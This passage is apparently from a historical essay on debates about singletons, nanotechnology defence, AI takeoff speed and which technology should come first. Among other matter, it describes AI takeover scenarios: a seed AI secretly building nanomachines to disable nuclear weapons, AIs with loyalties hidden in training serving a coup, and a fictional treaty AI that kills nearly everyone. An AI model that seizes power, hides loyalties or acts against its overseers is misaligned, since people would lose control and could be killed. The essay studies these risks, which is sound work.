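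The outcome of the transition depends on whether one power is in control before the first starships leave that nobody can call back. A signal to the nearest star beyond the Sun takes more than four years each way, so a singleton on Earth could not supervise a colony there. It would have to send only ships whose goals it trusted and make sure that every later generation copied those goals faithfully. Under the 2005 definition, such colonies would still be part of the singleton because they would share its values. Computers can copy a program almost perfectly, but a mind that keeps learning may reach conclusions that its makers did not, so Hanson's question about change within the parts is fair.

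### Could defence keep several powers alive?

Alexander Chislenko hoped for a more attractive kind of plural world, a free-market society of minds that would trade with one another, with none ruling the rest. He also knew how easily such hopes fail. In February 1998, he described the end of the Soviet Union, which he had lived through, as a "mini-singularity". Many people had worked hard and taken losses to bring the old system down. Then those who already held power, officially or otherwise, threw off the legal limits on it, wiped out ordinary people's savings and became enormously rich. A market needs someone to protect weaker traders from stronger ones, so Chislenko's society of minds would need either a referee or weapons that favour defence.

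Drexler proposed a defensive weapon called the active shield, made of nanomachines that would patrol an area and destroy dangerous replicators. He compared it to white blood cells, and called it active to distinguish it from a fixed wall. The shield would have to cope with anything an intelligent enemy could design, which is much harder than coping with nature. On 20 August 1997, Bostrom asked the list for any work on whether shields could stop an enemy with nanotechnology. Drexler had told him that nanotechnology and intelligent life could coexist stably. Bostrom tended to agree, but feared that the only way to reach that stable state might be to "tunnel" through a region in which no civilisation can survive.

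He borrowed the word from quantum physics, where a particle can appear on the far side of a barrier it lacks the energy to climb. A civilisation can't do that, because it has to survive every stage on the way, including any in which replicators can already kill everyone and no shield yet works. If Drexler was right that a replicator is much easier to design than a defence, such a stage would come unless somebody held the replicators back. The leading force in his book was supposed to do this, so the route to a safe world of several powers began with one power that could overrule the others.

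Finney hoped that the first laboratories would have defences in place before the worst attacks began, though he saw that they would probably have to make destructive replicators for tests, behind several layers of containment. He thought the defenders would have a chance because gray goo has to copy itself and protect its own machinery, which makes it as vulnerable as the things it eats. Bostrom replied that someone could design machines solely to destroy, and that these might have an easier task because destruction leads to lower energy. Sullivan answered that machines that don't copy themselves stay few in number, and that making goo out of diamond doesn't lead to lower energy. Both points are correct, but a factory can make such machines in large numbers.

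The list also discussed whether surveillance could replace shields. On 18 August 1997, Clemmensen wrote that governments have some chance of controlling nuclear weapons because making them takes a large industry that is hard to hide. The only control he could think of for nanotechnology was to use nanomachines to watch the whole population more closely than anybody had ever been watched, and he was not sure even this would help. Sandberg replied that a government trying to control the technology would be at a severe disadvantage against industrial spies, disgruntled experts and "nerds in basements reading Nanosystems". He argued that its measures would grow into a police state and might never work. He contrasted nerve gas, whose ingredients the authorities watch, with ammonium nitrate, which is too common to control.

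Sandberg thought that threats of retaliation would fail for a related reason. In a large enough population, somebody will ignore them. If ten million people could build a weapon that kills everyone, and each had one chance in a hundred million of using it in a given year, the risk would be nearly 10 percent a year and about 95 percent over thirty years. He preferred several active shields, each slightly different from everyone else's. This is good advice, because extra shields add nothing if they all share the same flaw. If three shields fail independently and each misses one attack in a hundred, all three miss only one in a million.

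Nobody on the list in 1997 had calculated how much time a defence would have. Robert Freitas, who designed medical nanorobots on paper, did so in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). He assumed that the smallest plausible replicator would contain about 70 million atoms and copy itself in about 100 seconds. In a little over two hours, the descendants of one such machine could in theory contain as much carbon as all living things. But drifting on the wind at 10 metres per second, they would need about a month to cover the Earth from a single starting point. An attacker could shorten this to six hours by releasing them at ten thousand sites, or to forty minutes with a million sites.

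Heat set a much tighter limit. Freitas assumed that turning living matter into nanomachines releases about 100 megajoules per kilogram made. If the replicators consumed the living world slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C, they would need about twenty months. If they worked faster, the planet would get hotter and satellites would detect the heat sooner. He therefore concluded that watchful authorities would have time to respond.

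Some of Freitas's other cases leave much less time. He imagined replicators that live in the air on sunlight and carbon dioxide. They would block 1 percent of sunlight after 1.85 days, when the instruments of the day would detect them, and nearly all of it about three and a half hours later. He proposed to sweep them up with a planet-wide net made by 88,000 tons of defensive nanorobots. More sensitive dust monitors might give an earlier warning.

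He thought defenders would have three advantages while an attacker's machines were still multiplying. Defenders could build their forces beforehand, their machines would not have to copy themselves while fighting, and wrecking a complicated machine takes less effort than making one. If a defending machine needs one second to disable a replicator that copies itself every 100 seconds, a defending force 1 percent as large can stop the replicators from increasing. Once the attackers stop multiplying and start to destroy, only the advantage of building forces beforehand remains fully effective.

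Deliberate killing is the hardest case for Freitas's defence. By his equations, destroying a person from within in one second takes about 40 grams of nanomachines, and the quantity is inversely proportional to the square root of the time allowed. Taking an hour would require about 0.7 grams per person, or 5,600 tons for eight billion people. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, a network of factories could make this in a day using 6.5 gigawatts, the output of a few large power stations. This is far too little to warm the planet, so defenders could not detect the production from a rise in global temperature. Against such an attack, Freitas relied on defensive machines inside people's bodies, and he extended the idea to all plants and animals. Inspecting each of their cells once a year would take about $10^{21}$ nanorobots, with a total volume of only 1,000 cubic metres.

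Freitas assumed throughout that the defenders' technology was about as good as the attackers'. His figures therefore support Finney's hope that near-equals could hold each other off, but they don't show that a country could resist a rival a generation ahead. Freitas also wanted a worldwide moratorium on free-living replicators, constant infrared surveillance of the Earth's surface and eventually nanomachines checking the land, sea and air. Somebody would have to run all this and overrule any government that objected, which makes the choice between one power and several less clear. Bostrom had described a singleton that leaves its inhabitants alone except to guarantee their security, and a shield covering the planet would come very close to being one.

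### The debate of 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the question at the end of 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. The exchange later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for a sudden rise in the intelligence of one AI. Nanotechnology was now a minor topic. They mainly argued about whether one project could overtake the rest of the world combined by building a program that improves itself.

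Yudkowsky thought the transition could end in one power. He expected intelligence to depend on a fairly small number of deep insights, so a small team that found the last of them might build an AI that pulled far ahead of its rivals within days or weeks. Hanson compared the transition with earlier jumps in growth that came with the human mind, farming and industry. The first farmers and the first industrial countries gained a great deal, but others copied them, and he thought each jump had left the gains less concentrated than the one before. Hanson expected intelligence to depend mostly on a large stock of knowledge and skills. If so, projects that traded these would beat any project that kept to itself, as Sullivan had argued in 1997 about laboratories. Yudkowsky replied that AIs with different designs would find it hard to use each other's knowledge.

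Yudkowsky also used the example of nanotechnology, where a group with a factory that can copy itself no longer needs the world economy and can grow on its own. Hanson answered with an essay he had written in 1999. *Dreams of Autarky* argues that people who imagine the future regularly overestimate how self-sufficient small groups will be. Real industries grow more dependent on outside suppliers as they advance. This is a strong general rule, but a mature nanofactory is the kind of machine that might be an exception.

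Another of Hanson's posts, *Total Tech Wars*, connected the debate to pre-emption. He warned that if people come to see a new technology as a fight that only one side can survive, they will stop cooperating and may bring about the war they fear. Gubrud had reached nearly the same conclusion about nanotechnology. In *Singletons Rule OK*, Yudkowsky answered that he was not eager for a fight. He believed that one AI would probably prevail whatever people felt about it, so they should make sure it was a good one.

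Later progress gives each of them some support. Developers of the leading AI systems use similar network designs, train them on much the same human writing and reproduce each other's methods quickly. Several companies have systems of roughly similar ability, and no small team has left the rest behind, which is closer to what Hanson expected. But he had defended Cyc, a project that had employed people since 1984 to enter common-sense facts by hand, and the systems that succeeded learned almost everything by a few general methods. We can't infer from this what happens once AI systems do most of the research themselves, which is the stage Yudkowsky was talking about.

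### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished having a *decisive strategic advantage* from forming a singleton, which the 1997 argument had treated as a single claim. A project has such an advantage if it is far enough ahead, in technology and otherwise, to take over the world completely, but it may choose not to form a singleton. His example was the United States during its nuclear monopoly, when it might have had such an advantage but did not use it to rule the world, although it is doubtful that 13 bombs in 1947 were enough to provide one.

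Bostrom argued that whether one project would get far ahead of the others depends mainly on the speed of the takeoff. If an AI goes from roughly human intelligence to far beyond it in hours, days or weeks, two independent projects are very unlikely to do so at the same time. If the rise takes decades, many projects can take part and none need get far ahead. If it takes months or a few years, either outcome is possible. In past technological races, the leader was mostly a few months to a few years ahead, so a typical lead would be decisive in a fast takeoff but of little use in a slow one.

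He also thought that a machine would be more likely than a government to use its advantage. People often stop short of seizing everything because they value additional power less than what they already have, because they dislike risk, or because their colleagues might refuse to help. A superintelligence might have goals for which more resources are always better, and it could act without colleagues. This greatly weakens Finney's argument about decent people, unless the machine's makers have given it similar scruples.

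Bostrom called the alternative a multipolar scenario, in which no single agent takes over the world. *Superintelligence 17*, part of an online reading guide to Bostrom's book, adds that such a world might come about by itself or because people chose it for safety. Bostrom did not think it had to last. Destruction or merger could still follow if several superintelligences fought until one was left, or signed a treaty strong enough to turn them into a singleton.

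### Newer answers, from 2025 and 2026

In *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025), Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought questioned whether the leader would need to attack anyone. He considered a country that leads in AI and can replace human workers with machines. If growth speeds up as its economy gets larger, a modest lead can turn into nearly all of the world's production. That would satisfy Bostrom's thesis without a war, and Finney's moral objection would hardly apply. But other countries would see it happening, and they control materials, markets and in some cases nuclear weapons. Their best chance to object would come early, while their share of the world economy was still large.

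*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a shorter route. A small group could take over a state that is already ahead of the others instead of having to defeat the world. Past coups needed soldiers and officials to obey, and many failed because these people refused. AI systems doing the same jobs might obey one leader, or have loyalties that someone hid in them during training. In 1997, people on the list usually treated each nanopower as a single actor. If the paper is right, the struggle inside the leading state or company could matter as much as the one between states.

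*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, contains the best-known proposal for keeping several powers in existence, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If a state aggressively pursues sole control through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds, first with cyberattacks and then, if necessary, by attacking its data centres. Since each side knows this, none should try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already more or less in this position.

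In the 1997 debate, deterrence meant that a threatened country could strike back with nuclear weapons. MAIM would work earlier, by preventing the decisive advantage from arising. It also depends on a difference that Clemmensen had noticed between nanotechnology and nuclear weapons. Large AI projects today need enormous buildings full of chips and large power supplies, which makes them much easier to find and damage than a secret laboratory with an assembler.

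Sabotage might not do enough damage, however. A six-month delay would cancel a six-month lead, but the leader could rebuild and would have learned to hide its next project better. Rivals would also have to decide when ordinary research had turned into a bid for control. If progress came from better programs instead of more chips, they might see nothing until it was too late. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation raised doubts about the plan in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), including about whether such threats would make a crisis safer or more dangerous. A government that expects an attack on its data centres has a reason to hurry or to strike first.

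If MAIM failed, the threatened states would still have their nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that AI is unlikely to remove this protection, because an attacker would have to find and destroy nearly every submarine and mobile missile at about the same time. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was less confident. He wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that very powerful AI might find ways to locate submarines or attack the satellites that warn of a launch. The two sides disagree about whether AI could meet the condition Bostrom set in 1997, that a leader must be able to protect itself from the weapons its rivals already have. Meeting it takes more than a clever plan, because the attacker has to trust a system it has never tested in a real war, and a failure rate of 1 percent could mean losing several cities.

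One ending of *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed scenario by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues, describes a merger. The leading American and Chinese AIs negotiate what both governments believe is a peace treaty, and together design a new AI to enforce it. The new AI serves the two AIs that made it, and later kills nearly everyone. Bostrom's 1997 argument seems to assume that a power joining a merger would keep a share of the result. The scenario is fictional, but it illustrates how countries could get no share if their AIs do the negotiating.

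## Which technology did these writers want to come first?

If one technology could give its first owner control over everyone else, the order in which technologies arrive might decide the future. By 1999 some of these writers were recommending an order as well as predicting one. Their advice depended on whether they thought anyone could defend against hostile replicators, whether they expected a superintelligence to be good, and whether they believed people could steer research at all.

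### Outracing nanotechnology

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) gave the most detailed recommendation. Yudkowsky wanted volunteers to write open-source AI tools, and expected an industry to grow around them. A research project would then use that industry's experience to build a seed AI called Elisson. His target was 2010, though he would have preferred 2005.

Yudkowsky wanted AI to come before nanotechnology. "To avoid losing," he wrote, "we need to outrace nanotechnology." He counted as failure any event that destroyed all intelligent life in the solar system, because nobody would be left to create a Singularity, and he thought nanotechnology was the most likely cause. He thought success required at least one transhuman mind with enough power to prevent a catastrophe, and AI seemed to him the best way to get one.

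In an appendix on what he called "navigation", he explained how to choose between plans. The value of an action $A$ is the value of each possible future $F$, weighted by how probable the action makes it:

$$V(A) = \sum_F P(F \mid A)\,V(F).$$

In his example, one action leads to nanotechnological war with a probability of 30 percent and to a Singularity with a probability of 50 percent. For another action, the figures are 20 and 45 percent. He did not say which is better. If a Singularity is worth $S$, a war costs $L$ and every other future counts as zero, the first action is better only if

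$$0.50S - 0.30L > 0.45S - 0.20L,$$

which means that $S$ must be more than twice $L$. Anyone who thinks the war would be more than half as bad as a Singularity would be good should choose the second. Yudkowsky said he never did such sums himself, because a rough idea of the relative sizes was enough.

He then estimated when each technology would arrive at the current rate of progress if none of the others came first. He put nanotechnology at about 2010, AI at 2020 and uploading at 2040. Nanotechnology would come first on those dates, but he thought that AI was relatively easy to speed up with money and programmers, and that uploading was much harder to speed up.

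Yudkowsky was in a hurry only because of the danger. In an early estimate quoted in *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, he gave humanity no more than a 30 percent chance. He added that, from an altruistic point of view, he did not otherwise care whether the Singularity came now or in ten thousand years. The deadline was wrong, since 2010 passed without an assembler. He had allowed for slower progress but thought it reckless to count on it.

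He also saw little hope in defence. In January 1999 Yudkowsky called active shields "a pipe dream". He accepted that they might stop malfunctioning assemblers, but thought that military replicators would win every time, and cited Gubrud's paper as the only halfway sane analysis he had seen. That August, Yudkowsky (1999), in *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*, guessed how long various inventions would take after the first assembler:

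- three months for military replicators
- six months for spaceships
- a year for shields against ordinary gray goo
- two years for a working colony on the Moon
- four years for uploading.

If these guesses are right, the weapons come before any defence and before anyone can escape.

Yudkowsky was answering den Otter, a list member who wanted uploading to come first and saw no reason to trust an AI more than himself. Den Otter also asked why Yudkowsky would not try to stop nanotechnology if he expected it to blow up the world. Yudkowsky replied that he could stop only the people he could influence, who were probably the least dangerous, and that attacking them would invite attacks on AI researchers. He agreed that AI was at least as destructive as nanotechnology, but argued that "the difference is that an AI can have a conscience."

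Yudkowsky relied heavily on that conscience in the final stage of the plan. Once Elisson was nearly intelligent enough, the project would quietly rent a supercomputer to run it on. He also wanted a small laboratory ready in the basement, with a scanning tunnelling microscope, a DNA sequencer and a machine for making proteins. He expected the AI to develop full nanotechnology there in a couple of days, or a couple of weeks at most. Its assemblers would then multiply in secret until there were enough to disable the world's nuclear weapons. Nanotechnology still provides the decisive power in this plan, but AI has to come first so that a superintelligence, rather than a government, is the first to own nanotechnology.

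If nanotechnology came first anyway, Yudkowsky hoped to have space stations where some people could survive. But he thought the most effective preparation was to design an AI in advance and run it as soon as somebody built nanocomputers. Enormous searches might make up for the AI's lack of intelligence, much as they had allowed the chess computer Deep Blue to beat Kasparov. This plan would bring a superintelligence soon after nanotechnology, but its makers might have very little idea what its goals would be.

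### Would a superintelligence work out what is right?

On the Extropians list in December 1998, Yudkowsky (1998) assumed that moral questions have real answers that do not depend on anyone's opinion. He did not claim to know them, but thought it was good without qualification for a superintelligence to find them and act on them. This premise made all this hurry look safe because, if he was right, the people who built the superintelligence would not need to choose its values, and might do harm by trying.

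Yudkowsky did not use "good" to mean that people would necessarily survive. He wrote that he would defer to a superintelligence's opinion even if he knew it would result in our death. Paul Hughes had asked for a more cautious approach, and when asked what anyone could gain from delay, he answered, "My life for starters." He was willing to embrace the Singularity only if he would continue to exist.

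Bostrom replied on 4 December that people already know some moral truths, for example that it is wrong to torture innocent people for a little fun. He argued that if it is also good for the people now alive to survive, their survival has to count when deciding how hard to push for a Singularity. He thought it would be right to wait a year if doing so would dramatically improve everyone's chances.

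In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky expected the Singularity to prevent about 150,000 deaths a day, so a year's delay would mean about 55 million more deaths. With six billion people alive, raising everyone's chance of survival by one percentage point would save an expected 60 million. Bostrom's year of waiting would therefore save as many lives as it lost if it raised that chance by slightly less than one point, even without counting future generations.

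In a passage that Yudkowsky quoted on 6 December, Bostrom accepted that a sufficiently intelligent mind should be able to recognise good and bad, but wrote that whether it acts on that knowledge depends on how moral it is. He therefore wanted people to build strong moral drives into a superintelligence and link them to a system that values human survival. Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer".

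He asked what would happen if the makers got it wrong. A rigid definition of "human" might keep people alive for an unimaginably long time while forbidding them to upload or even to relieve their boredom. Bostrom (1998) answered the next day that a mistake might be disastrous, but that safeguards could make this one unlikely, perhaps by letting humans and their descendants overrule the other laws by a democratic vote. He also thought a superintelligence could work out what people mean by their moral words, so its makers would not have to define everything.

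Bostrom was right on the central point that greater intelligence may not bring better values. A thief may understand that stealing is wrong, and nobody has shown that being more intelligent would make him care. Bostrom later called the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal the *orthogonality thesis*. Yudkowsky's warning about rigid definitions was also good, but it is a reason to choose the values carefully. It applies to Bostrom's democratic safeguard too, because somebody has to define who counts as a human descendant and may vote.

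Yudkowsky compared the Singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop or divert. Bostrom proposed climbing aboard before it picked up speed and trying to get into the driver's seat. He said he would favour human survival even if doing so was slightly immoral, because people want to survive. He added that sparing them would require little and would guard against the chance that human life has great moral value.

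### The turn to Friendly AI

In July 2000, Yudkowsky and two supporters founded the Singularity Institute, and he added a note to *The Plan to Singularity* in which he called much of it obsolete. He wrote that a private team would probably build the seed AI and that there might be no need for an open-source project or an AI industry. His reason was that a better understanding of seed AI might let a team build one with fewer resources, and he did not mention safety in the note.

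But in 2000 and 2001 he also worked on the problem Bostrom had pressed him on. He used the term *Friendly AI* for an AI designed to be benevolent towards people. *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), a book-length document, proposed making friendliness the AI's highest goal. The AI would treat what its programmers told it as evidence about what friendliness means, not as a final definition. If they made a mistake, the AI should want them to correct it. This answered his own 1998 objection and drew on Bostrom's idea that the machine could work out what people meant.

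The new aim weakened the case for haste without removing it. Suppose that the risk of nanotechnological war is 7 percent a year and that a project could switch on an AI today. If any superintelligence would do what is right, waiting a year only adds to the danger. If the AI has a 50 percent chance of being friendly and another year's work would raise this to 60 percent, the chance of a good outcome after waiting is

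$$0.93 \times 0.60 \approx 56\%,$$

so the project should wait. If the year would only raise the chance from 90 to 92 percent, waiting would lower the overall chance to about 86 percent, and the project should go ahead. In the new version of the argument, the speed at which safety work makes progress matters as much as the date of the first assembler.

Yudkowsky continued to oppose general restrictions on AI and wanted people to support projects that took friendliness seriously. He later said he did not understand until late 2002 how difficult and dangerous the task was.

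### Guidelines or relinquishment?

Drexler wanted responsible developers to build nanotechnology first and use their lead to prepare defences. In February 1999 he and eleven others, including Merkle and Miller, met in Monterey, California, to draft guidelines for the research. The Foresight Institute published them in June 2000 and announced them in *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000). Jacobstein wrote in *Technical Considerations in the Foresight Guidelines for Nanotechnology Development* that they were meant to support the active development of nanotechnology while minimising the risks.

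The most important rule is that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural environment. The Foresight Institute suggested making a replicator depend on an artificial "vitamin" that does not exist in nature or on instructions broadcast from outside, or giving it a program that stops it after a certain date. It also suggested encrypting the blueprint, so that any copying error would make the whole blueprint unusable. Without encryption, an error might produce a slightly different replicator that still works, and natural selection could then improve it. A later version from the Foresight Institute describes factories whose separate machines are as inert as a light bulb removed from its socket.

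These are sensible precautions against accidents, but they depend on people choosing to take them. The drafters' model was the American guidelines on recombinant DNA, which privately funded researchers had followed voluntarily. They hoped insurance discounts would encourage developers to comply, and wanted those who refused to lose access to technology and markets. They did not endorse a treaty because they thought a 99.99 percent effective ban would leave the technology to the 0.01 percent who ignored the ban.

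This argument also counts against the guidelines. If one laboratory in ten thousand wants to build a weapon, it will ignore guidelines as readily as a ban. But under guidelines the other 9,999 could still work on defences, which might be enough if defence is possible and they are far enough ahead.

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, proposed stopping some of the research altogether. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, a *Wired* essay, Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. He dated his unease to a 1998 conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He wrote that "the only realistic alternative I see is relinquishment" (quoted on the website of the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy), meaning that people should limit the most dangerous technologies and the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.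 He thought physicists had failed to do this with the atomic bomb, and wanted scientists to do better.

Max More replied within weeks in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), calling Joy's proposal unrealistic and accusing him of ignoring people who had studied these dangers for years. Joy did take part in a Foresight workshop that May, where he suggested requiring developers to carry insurance.

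Joy's position has some historical support, because the United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969 and most countries later signed a treaty banning them. But the Soviet Union also signed, and then ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme. *The Plan to Singularity* is also evidence against Joy, because in it Yudkowsky wrote that if governments banned AI research, his project should be ready to move to Australia or China, or to continue underground with encrypted messages.

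### Bostrom's order

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sought a middle course between leaving technology unrestricted and banning it. He defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He tentatively ranked the sudden ways this could happen, placing the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and a badly programmed superintelligence fourth. His example of the latter was a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculator, killing the person who asked.

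Like Drexler, Bostrom expected a dangerous period between the first destructive replicators and a defence against them. He doubted that anyone could prevent a useful technology forever, but thought people could affect how quickly each technology arrived and perhaps the order. He used the term *differential technological development* for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. For example, vaccines should come before engineered germs, and defences against replicators should come before many groups can build replicators.

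Bostrom wanted superintelligence to arrive early, and before nanotechnology. He argued that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway. It could also advise on policy and speed up work on nanotechnology, which would shorten the dangerous period, but nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. His main exception was that nanotechnology might have to come first if it was important to reach superintelligence through uploading, which nanotechnology would make much easier.

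If, for example, the chance of a fatal attack is 3 percent a year, a ten-year gap between the weapon and the defence carries a risk of about 26 percent. If a superintelligence cuts the gap to one year, the risk falls to 3 percent. This assumes that attackers still take as long to prepare. If they also had superintelligences, they might attack sooner, and much of the benefit would disappear.

Bostrom was also prepared to see force used to control which technology came first. He thought that if one laboratory had an assembler, others were close behind, and nobody had a working defence, states should agree to limit and monitor the use of assemblers. They should first try to persuade any state that refused. If that failed, they would have to threaten or use force, but no more than necessary, and might afterwards compensate the country's people. This is close to what Drexler wanted from his leading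 force. Such a policy could also start the war it is meant to prevent, particularly if the state that refuses has nuclear weapons.

### What each order assumes

| What should come first | Offence and defence | Values of a superintelligence | Steering research |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Yudkowsky, 1999:** AI, as fast as possible | Military replicators beat any shield | It will find out what is right and do it | Nobody can stop nanotechnology, but a few people can speed up AI |
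| **Yudkowsky, 2001:** AI designed to be friendly | Much the same | They depend on its design | Careful projects can stay ahead of careless ones |
| **Foresight Institute:** nanotechnology with safeguards and defences | Defenders can win if they have a lead | The guidelines do not cover this | Most developers will follow reasonable rules, while strict ones drive research underground |
| **Joy:** neither, at least in their most dangerous forms | Defence is too unreliable to depend on | Intelligent machines may displace people | Scientists and governments can agree to stop |
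| **Bostrom, 2002:** defences before weapons, and superintelligence before nanotechnology | Attack is easier at first, but defence may catch up | They depend on its makers, who may make mistakes | Bans leak, but people can change the speed and order |

Yudkowsky's first plan fails worst if its assumption about values is false. It would give a nanotechnology laboratory to a mind whose goals nobody had chosen or checked, and the mind's makers, in their hurry, would have skipped the work that might have revealed the problem. His second plan avoids this only if a careful team finishes before a careless one, and work on friendliness takes time, which puts the careful team at a disadvantage.

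The Foresight approach fails if attack remains easier than defence however large the defenders' lead, because responsible developers would then only make the weapons arrive sooner. Joy's proposal fails if even one capable group continues the research in secret, because everyone else will have stopped work that might have produced a defence. But if no defence is possible, Joy's critics have no better answer, since even a ban that some groups evade might delay the weapons.

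Bostrom's order depends on his claim that people will have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway. That is probably true, but the danger need not be equally great whenever they face it. Suppose that the risk from superintelligence is 20 percent whether it comes early or ten years later. Using the earlier figures for nanotechnology, the chance of surviving both is

$$0.80 \times 0.97 \approx 78\%$$

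if superintelligence comes first, and

$$0.74 \times 0.80 \approx 59\%$$

if nanotechnology comes first. But if ten more years of work would reduce the risk from superintelligence from 50 percent to 20 percent, superintelligence first gives only 49 percent, and the other order is better. The two are equal when the early risk is about 39 percent. Bostrom's order may still be right even then, because nanocomputers could make a superintelligence so easy to build that nobody would get the ten years.

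Later work has not settled which technology should come first. *Differential technological development: some early thinking* describes a simple model, based on survey estimates of global risks, in which faster progress in AI could easily reduce the total risk of human extinction. But the result depends heavily on numbers that are very hard to estimate, and other plausible values reverse it.

Gubrud's warning about arms races also applies to AI. The philosopher David Chalmers had suggested that people might choose to slow down AI because of the risks, but Shulman (2011), writing for the Singularity Institute, pointed out that states racing for a military lead could have reasons to pursue even very dangerous research. Yudkowsky hoped his warnings would persuade a few careful people to build a superintelligence first, but a government that believed him would have had the same reason to start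 its own project.
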